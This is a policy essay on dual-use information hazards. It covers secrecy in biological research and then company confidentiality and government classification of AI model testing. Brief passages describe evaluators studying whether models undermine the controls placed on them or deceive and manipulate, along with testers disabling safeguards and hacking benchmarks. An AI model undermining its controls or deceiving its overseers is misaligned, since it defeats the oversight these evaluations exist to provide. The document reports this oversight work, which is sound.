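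Critics worried that the method could be used to recreate smallpox, which has been eradicated and officially survives in only two laboratories. If a small team could assemble one poxvirus from purchased DNA, guarding the last smallpox samples would offer less protection. Evans replied that the possibility had been obvious for years and that a demonstration would make governments take it seriously. He told a WHO committee about the result in November 2016, and the public learned of it from a news report the following summer.

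*Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* accepted it after the journal's committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, and published it in January 2018. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so the two rejections do not prove that the editors thought the paper dangerous. Even if they did, their caution would only have delayed publication, because the paper could be published as long as one journal accepted it.

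### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each must guess whether the action is wise. Some will guess too optimistically. Since it takes only one person to act, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, even if everyone in it is well-meaning and careful.

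Suppose five laboratories make the same dangerous finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. That chance rises to 65% with ten laboratories and 88% with twenty. In general, the chance that at least one of *n* laboratories publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the error rate of each. To bring the risk for five laboratories down to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

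These figures assume that the laboratories' mistakes are independent. In practice, their scientists read the same journals and share the same incentives, so they will often make the same mistake, and the true risk lies somewhere between 10% and 41%. Whether or not the mistakes are independent, one scientist's restraint protects the public only if everyone else holds back too. An international body that collected the finding from all five laboratories would add a sixth party able to publish it by mistake.

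Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position lean towards conformity: talk to one another, take a vote, or defer to someone with the authority to choose for the group. The choice of rule matters a lot. If all five laboratories must agree before anyone publishes, a dangerous paper gets through only when all five err, a one in 100,000 chance. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless and useful paper, the group will block that paper 41% of the time. A majority vote keeps both error rates below 1%, again assuming independent mistakes.

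Expert review has already given cautious reviewers something close to a veto. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described the expert review of a sensitive report that his company had written with Microsoft. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk, and the most cautious tended to have the most influence because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. At EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, reviewers agreed fairly easily. Nick Sofroniew of the company thought this might be because it had told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks.

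Acting alone can also be the right choice. In *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University recalls that a researcher in China published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020 without asking the government's permission. This would have breached a norm of waiting for the group, but work on diagnostic tests began from that sequence.

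### The dispute over restraint

People who favour restraint point out that a journal can still publish a paper after delaying it by a year, but cannot undo publishing it too early. They also have evidence that terrorists read the literature. Atanda and colleagues describe how Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical books and journals. His group built a crude laboratory and began growing bacteria. It never carried out an anthrax attack, which suggests that reading the literature was easier than using it, but a better-organised group might have got further with the same publications.

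Their opponents mainly complain that secrecy slows the search for countermeasures, prevents other scientists from checking a claim, and lets a few people decide for everyone. A case from 2013 illustrates all three complaints. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. As Lewis and colleagues observe, this also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories finally received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The reason for withholding the sequence had been at least partly wrong, and withholding it had made the mistake harder to find.

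Paul Keim, who was acting chair of the American advisory board during the H5N1 dispute, wrote afterwards that it is unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. Such motives are hard to rule out in any system that lets discoverers decide what to withhold. A scientist who withholds a sequence for safety also keeps a head start on the next paper, and outsiders cannot tell which was the main motive.

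The mousepox case of 2001 is harder to settle. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers immediately asked whether the same change could defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government thought publication was safer because another team might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Others thought the paper should never have been published. Some experts later credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompting work on smallpox drugs.

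Lewis and colleagues judge the two cases by their worst outcomes. A new toxin might become a weapon of terror but probably not a global catastrophe, so they lean towards at least limited disclosure of the sequence. A vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so the reasons for publishing the mousepox result must be stronger. This seems a better guide than a general preference for openness or secrecy, but it relies on guessing how bad the worst outcome would be, because nobody can safely test that. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that his company could not make its suspect proteins in a laboratory to see whether they were excellent weapons.

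### Stopping the experiment instead

One way to avoid the argument over publication is to stop the research from being done. In the summer of 2026 the White House issued a policy that ends federal funding for seven kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a pathogen new and more harmful abilities. According to a Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the list includes work that could make pathogens more transmissible or help them evade immunity, the revival of extinct pathogens, and "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. An independent board will take over reviews from the agencies that fund the research. Institutions that break the rules may lose their grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

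SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter control, told the Chinese outlet's source that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, one of Lewis's co-authors, said the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

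The policy covers only federally funded research, and extending it to private work would require an act of Congress. It also leaves open what to do with accidental findings such as the mousepox team's.

### Four schemes for controlling the information

Several organisations have tried to write rules for information that already exists or soon will. RAND, a US research organisation, developed the procedure that Atanda and colleagues describe for judging its own biosecurity findings. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how the Paraphrase Project, a study of AI-designed proteins, shares its sensitive material. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for data that could train biological AI models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit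 Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), deals with the models themselves. The last three use forms of tiered access, in which only users who pass stricter checks get the more dangerous data or tools.

| Scheme | Who decides | What users or readers may not get | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's two-part assessment | The organisation's leaders; a review board may advise them | Methods and sensitive data at intermediate risk; all results at high risk, except for selected readers | The framework has no appeal stage |
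| Paraphrase Project | An expert committee at a biosecurity non-profit | Sensitive data and software, according to tier | Microsoft describes no appeal |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Researchers first, then local or regional committees, under rules from a new national board | Newly created pathogen data at levels 1 to 4 | Researchers and committees, to an independent body |
| NTI's managed access | The tool's developer or the platform that hosts it | Direct access to riskier models, or any access, for users who fail the checks | The framework has no appeal stage |

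At RAND, the lead researcher submits a short form with the project proposal, saying whether the work is likely to produce an information hazard, who might exploit it and what good it could do. A longer form follows within eight weeks of the start, and the team repeats both forms at the end of the project, before publication. The researchers score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the two scores into a risk group. A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence is in the intermediate group, so the team may publish its results without the methods or sensitive data. For the highest risk group, the recommendation is not to do the research.

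Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of disaster in the same box, although the second implies a hundred times as much expected harm. They advise special care with unlikely but severe events, which matter most in a pandemic. The framework also relies heavily on self-regulation. The review board can include outsiders, but RAND's leaders choose when to convene it and may disregard its advice. An expert consulted for the project also warned that once a researcher has given information to a government, even on a need-to-know basis, it is very difficult to control where it goes next.

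### The Paraphrase Project

The Paraphrase Project built the arrangement that was missing in 2012. In late 2023 Microsoft researchers, working entirely on computers, found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern, such as the poison ricin, so that DNA manufacturers' screening software failed to recognise them. Manufacturers screen orders, in some cases while the sequences stay encrypted, to avoid making dangerous DNA for customers they don't know. Microsoft borrowed a custom from cybersecurity, in which the finder of a flaw keeps it confidential until a fix is ready. The team and its partners spent ten months privately improving the screening, and disclosed the problem after manufacturers had widely adopted the fix.

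*Science* published the paper in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code. Researchers who want these apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to complete software, with different conditions for each. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

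Unlike most official secrecy, the scheme provides for declassification when the risk subsides and sets out a procedure for passing the material to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also paid for an endowment to keep the programme running, which other organisations may find hard to copy. Carter and Butchello interviewed a small international organisation that was planning tiered access to similar material and was worried about staff time for checking applicants and legal fees for the agreements.

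Confidentiality worked well here because someone could repair the screening software. A virus cannot be fixed with a software update, and a new vaccine takes far longer than ten months to reach most of the world. The method therefore suits flaws in defences better than discoveries about pathogens.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues want to control data because controlling AI models looks impractical. Academic biologists usually share their models openly, and other researchers adapt them. Laboratory data on how viruses behave takes money and expertise to produce, so fewer people hold it.

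The five levels work as follows:

- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Users need an account, and the provider logs what they do.
- Level 2 concerns traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals. Users must prove their identity.
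- Level 3 concerns traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion in viruses likely to infect people. Users need approval for each purpose.
- Level 4 concerns variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms. Users go through screening in advance.

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results would come out. England already has such a system, OpenSAFELY, for patient records.

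Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data during training, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Pannu, a co-author of the proposal who also worked on Evo 2, told Cognitive Revolution that its performance on those tasks was effectively random. But some of the people who wrote the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and it improved at predicting others it had not seen. Leaving data out therefore protects the public only while other people cannot easily put it back. It also hinders legitimate users, as Sofroniew acknowledged at the National Academies workshop, because many researchers use such models to develop vaccines.

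The levels would apply only to new data. Yassif, writing for NTI, argues that trying to redact data that is already public would probably fail and could damage health systems that depend on it, and that most of the data for future models does not exist yet. But many viral sequences are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need laboratory measurements of what each sequence does, though they admit that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If those models become good enough, restricting new measurements will achieve much less.

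Of the four schemes, this one gives researchers the most protection from arbitrary decisions. The proposed Pathogen Data Board would publish objective rules, committees would have to answer by a deadline, and scientists could appeal refusals to a neutral body. These safeguards are a response to researchers' complaints about slow and obscure decisions on access to human genetic data. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with public grants. Congress would have to create the board, and other countries with large biological laboratories would need similar rules, since data can cross a border in seconds.

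Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would remain at level 0 and that the top levels would affect at most a few dozen laboratories. She says that nobody has the figures.

### Would the levels have slowed the response to COVID-19?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, praises the proposal and then considers how it would have applied to research in early 2020. Scientists publicly shared the virus's first genome on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus's spike protein attached to human cells, and vaccine makers were choosing their designs. The post suggests that much of this work would have fallen under level 3 or 4.

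Bloomfield and colleagues had anticipated the problem and proposed lifting restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. The blog's author acknowledges this but doubts the exception could work in time. In January 2020 nobody knew a pandemic was coming, and a panel of experts would have had to decide whether an obscure respiratory virus qualified, possibly before the panel had ever met. The WHO did not describe the outbreak as a pandemic until March.

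Pannu's interview predates the post, but it helps show how much a delay would have mattered. She recalls that designing the vaccine on a computer was very fast, and that trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. Because all of those steps had to wait for the design, a week spent waiting for data would have delayed the vaccine by a week. She also points out that the designers knew to target the spike protein because of earlier research on SARS, a related virus. Under the proposed levels, some comparable research would sit in a secure system, and a company without approval would have to apply for it during an emergency.

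The objection is therefore a sound criticism of the exception, but a weaker one of the levels. The rules could lift restrictions automatically when a health agency reports an unexplained cluster of cases, and let the panel restore them later. They could also let vaccine developers get approval in advance. With either change, dangerous data would sometimes get out because of a false alarm.

### Checking the user of an AI tool

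Carter and Butchello sort biological AI tools into four levels by how useful they would be for causing harm. Anyone may download a tool at the lowest level. At level 2, a user needs an identifiable link to an institution. At level 3, the user must also pass a firmer identity check and give a reason for wanting the tool. Level 4 requires a specific project, which the provider can confirm through grant documents or a colleague.

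The developer can relax these requirements by one level if users reach the tool through an online interface without receiving the model. The developer can then watch for strange requests and refuse them. An interface may also widen access, since it spares scientists the cost of powerful computers. A full download has neither advantage, and the recipient can remove any safeguards.

Such checks favour people at famous, wealthy institutions. Several experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria so that researchers in poorer countries would not lose out. One noted that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves if their research interests could attract funding cuts or intimidation. Others thought foreign users might not trust a platform run by the US government, which is a reason to consider an international host.

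Pannu is hopeful about international cooperation on data controls. She argues that states have little use for a pandemic virus, because it cannot be aimed and would likely infect their own people. In her view, this gives China and the United States a shared interest in keeping the relevant data from terrorists. However, recent cases complicate her argument. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic struggled to determine intent, and linked significant dual-use research to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls".

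The company concluded that providers need better evidence about accounts and institutions to establish who is legitimate. Such evidence would help against an impostor, but much less against a virologist in a government laboratory, who could meet every requirement for NTI's highest level with a genuine employer, a list of publications, a funded project and a colleague willing to vouch for it.

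## AI secrets: company confidentiality and government classification

AI companies are allowed to keep most of what they learn about their models private, and trade secret law protects that choice, though a few recent laws require some disclosure. They face much less pressure to explain what they withhold than biologists, who have to justify withholding a finding to colleagues who expect to read it. Since June 2026, the US government has also moved to classify some of its own tests of AI models, so a company and the government can now both hold secrets about the same model.

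### What trade secret law protects

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner guards it and it is valuable because other people do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out. Many other countries have similar rules because the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect undisclosed business information. Companies do not register trade secrets. If a dispute reaches court, the judge looks at how the company guarded the information, including who could open the files and whether staff and partners had signed confidentiality agreements.

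Trade secret law forbids only improper ways of obtaining a secret, such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise of confidentiality. It allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully acquired product to learn how it works. An engineer who independently arrives at OpenAI's training method may use it, sell it or post it online. The born secret doctrine for nuclear data has no such exceptions.

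Posting a trade secret publicly ends its legal protection, even if the person who posted it stole it, because information that is generally known is no longer secret. The owner can sue the thief but usually cannot stop strangers from using what they have read in public. In the United States, thieves of trade secrets face up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if they meant to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences. He had copied files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms.

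A company can share its secrets with a government in confidence without losing legal protection for them. US officials who leak them can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold them from the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so a government that breaks a promise of confidentiality may owe the owner compensation.

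A company that shared its secrets with a combined body would have weaker remedies, because staff of international organisations are generally immune from national courts for their official acts. Whistleblowers would also have less legal protection. The 2016 Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official in order to report a suspected violation of law. It does not mention international bodies, so a company might be able to sue an engineer who took the same evidence to one.

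Trade secret law also applies regardless of how dangerous the information is. It protects the owner's investment and does not stop the owner from publishing a hazardous method.

### Weights, training methods, test results and user data

Companies tend to call all their unpublished information "confidential", but the four kinds that matter most to a threat assessor leak in different ways and lose their value at different speeds.

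To steal model weights, a thief has to get into the company's computers and copy a great deal of data without anyone noticing, and a partial copy is of little use. A complete copy loses commercial value as better models appear, but it may remain dangerous for longer, because a model that can help with a pathogen today will still be able to do so when it is obsolete. Rivals can also capture some of a model's abilities without the weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation.

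Training methods are easier to take because an engineer can remember them. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A new employer cannot lawfully use the old employer's secrets, but it is hard to prove where an idea came from. Since several laboratories work on the same problems, a rival may also soon find the method independently. These secrets are therefore most valuable when they are new, which is also when an assessor forecasting the next model would most like to see them.

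A safety test result may fit in a single sentence, such as "the model completed the attack in six of ten attempts". If it leaks, it can embarrass the company or show criminals which model to use. If the test questions become public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well using memorized answers. A company can therefore have good reason to keep the questions secret even when it has little reason to hide the score.

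User data belongs partly to the users. Their conversations may contain the best evidence that someone is planning an attack, but privacy law and the company's promises limit whom the company may tell. A person's medical history or political opinions remain sensitive after a year, unlike a training method. An assessment can often leave out names, as Anthropic's account of the five cases of possible biological misuse did.

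Assessors can learn a lot about a model without having its weights. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with leading American models in simulated cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The testers needed access that ordinary customers don't get, but the method didn't require the companies to hand over the weights.

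### What the disclosure laws let companies withhold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its strictest requirements on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report summarising the results of their assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These incidents include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

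Companies may redact these documents to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years. No official approves the redactions beforehand, but an investigator could later compare the two versions and see whether a company had hidden an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

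The state's Office of Emergency Services receives information that the public does not. This office coordinates California's response to earthquakes, wildfires, floods and radiological emergencies, which makes it one of the few all-hazards bodies anywhere with a legal right to hear from AI companies. It receives:

- reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must send within 15 days of discovering them;
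- reports of such incidents from members of the public; and
- summaries of the large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's public records law does not apply to the reports. The office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law does not list foreign governments or international organisations among the recipients.

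The office will still get only summaries of the internal assessments, without the test records a specialist would need to check them. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company could have its most dangerous model stolen and have no duty to report the theft under this heading. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. If only two or three companies report in a year, the office may find it hard to say anything specific without revealing which company had the problem.

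New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 let companies redact their published safety plans, but required them to give the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request, a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Later amendments made the Act, including its approach to redactions, similar to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

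The European Union's AI Act gives officials access to more information. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including details of the model's architecture, training methods and computing power, and show it to the EU's AI Office on request. For the most capable models, they must also report serious incidents. The European Commission can conduct its own evaluation of a model and demand access to it, including its source code. Much of this information never becomes public.

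In return, Article 78 of the Act binds everyone who handles the information to confidentiality. Officials may ask only for what is strictly necessary, must protect it against intrusion, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion makes leaks less likely, but officials may then lack old records when a slow-moving threat becomes clear. Article 78 is unusual in allowing the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in other countries, if an agreement guarantees adequate protection. A combined body might be able to build on this clause, although the clause refers to national regulators and does not mention international organisations.

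### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 the two leading American companies let outsiders see more than any of these laws require. In September several companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, would have "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish their reasoning and conclusions.

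Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The first test of redaction came within weeks, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended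 on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic said the details it removed might help rival developers move faster. That could be a commercial reason, or a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast. Readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered, and the same doubt arose about biologists who withhold a sequence and keep a head start on the next paper. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but only METR and Anthropic could examine it.

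OpenAI sets tighter terms for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 include giving the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

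Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which a team of six will study whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them or on their successors. The team will look at training, evaluations and the models that OpenAI's own staff use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits under which it worked, a condition Apollo considers essential. Without that right, readers could mistake a narrow inspection for a full one.

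Critics compared the programme with the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge, though he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. He thought the programme plausibly met the weaker commitment in the White House accord.

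A delay is easiest to defend when the company can use the time to fix something, as DNA manufacturers did during the Paraphrase Project. It is harder to defend when a model already in use is found to be dangerous in a way nobody knows how to fix. Redactions are also a problem for an international body, because an evaluator who has promised a company confidentiality cannot share the redacted evidence with anyone else. A combined body that relied on METR's work would get METR's conclusions and have to trust its judgement.

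### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

Until 2026 the US government's own tests of AI models relied mainly on voluntary agreements and company confidentiality. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let officials test models before and after release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for making the results public.

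President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

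The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure apply to the government's access and protect the company's trade secrets. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

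The government can classify its tests of a model without the model itself becoming classified. Under the ordinary US classification rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The NSA's test questions and scores qualify. A company's own research does not become classified merely because the company shares it with the government, though officials can classify the conclusions they draw from it. Model outputs might be an exception if they contained Restricted Data. Officials can also use export controls, which they used in June to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market.

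The order's classified process covers cyber capabilities but not biological or nuclear ones. A model's hacking score may therefore be classified, while its biology results remain confidential to the company, which is free to publish them.

The White House finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but did not release it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the threshold is classified, but the order does not classify the framework. An official said the White House does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

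People briefed at White House meetings revealed some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log who did. Companies not invited to the meetings did not know what the framework contained. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

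A smaller company is in much the same position as a private physicist under the Atomic Energy Act. It cannot read the threshold, so it has to ask officials whether its model exceeds that level. Guessing wrong has milder consequences for the company, because the framework is voluntary and a wrong guess is not a crime.

### Has CAISI stopped publishing?

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, cited reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings from testing frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Five months later, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

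That description is too broad, because the centre's website lists several publications after June. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 17 and judged this Chinese model probably the most capable one with downloadable weights at its release. It found the model's hacking ability comparable to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on July 23, and the centre updated it in August. NIST's publication list also includes an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on August 14, a guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, which is open for comment until February 2027.

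Every model the centre has evaluated by name in these later publications is Chinese. The Kimi K3 assessment groups American models together without naming them, so readers can learn that some are much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but not which ones. The most capable of them completed an average of 28.5 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, they gained the most serious kind of control over the target in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

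The halt may have changed less than the news reports suggest, because reports on American models may already have become rare. In 2024 the centre's predecessor published the results of tests it had run with Britain on American models before their release. But since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre CAISI in June 2025, the model evaluations on NIST's list have concerned Chinese systems. Outsiders cannot tell how many finished reports the centre has withheld.

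The centre has also moved closer to the White House. By October it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The centre had no permanent leader, and its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The wording leaves classified evaluations to other agencies.

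### Arguments for and against the secrecy

Governments have sound reasons to classify tests of an AI model's hacking ability. A test may use real software flaws that nobody has repaired, and publishing it would reveal those flaws to attackers. A foreign intelligence service could use a ranking of models by hacking skill to choose which one to steal. A developer could tune a model to score just below a published threshold. Secrecy may also lead to more sharing, since companies will show officials their unreleased models more readily if they trust the officials not to publish what they see. The Congressional Research Service notes that early access could help officials find vulnerabilities and potential abuse sooner.

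Budd accepts much of this case. In his letter, he praises the NSA's expertise and warns that adversaries could steal American technology or corrupt the data on which models depend. But he objects that public results are also useful. Other researchers build on them, and CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

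Budd's request could be met for many results. Officials could publish that a model is easy to hijack without publishing the method, as the GLM-5.2 assessment did when it compared models' resistance to attack. The centre's continuing reports on Chinese models suggest that the administration sees little danger in publishing such results. It may have a better reason to withhold results on American models, since those models are more capable and their makers shared them in confidence. But withholding them also spares American companies bad publicity, and the public cannot judge which reason matters more. Some critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that the centre's findings could be altered or toned down in deference to the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more influence and money.

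The secrecy of the framework is harder to justify than the secrecy of the tests. Publishing a rule about who may look at a model and how long they may keep it would not show anyone how to attack a computer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. While the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether companies have kept to them.

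The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of AI models and data on cyber threats could become a target for malicious actors. A combined body would be an even more attractive one, because it would hold such details from more than one country, along with nuclear and biological secrets.

### Who tests first, Washington or London?

Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the leading AI companies had voluntarily let it test their models before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report that Stan (2026) describes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.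 A senior US official said the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It had made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a set of American organisations, and did not give it to the institute. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to the model.

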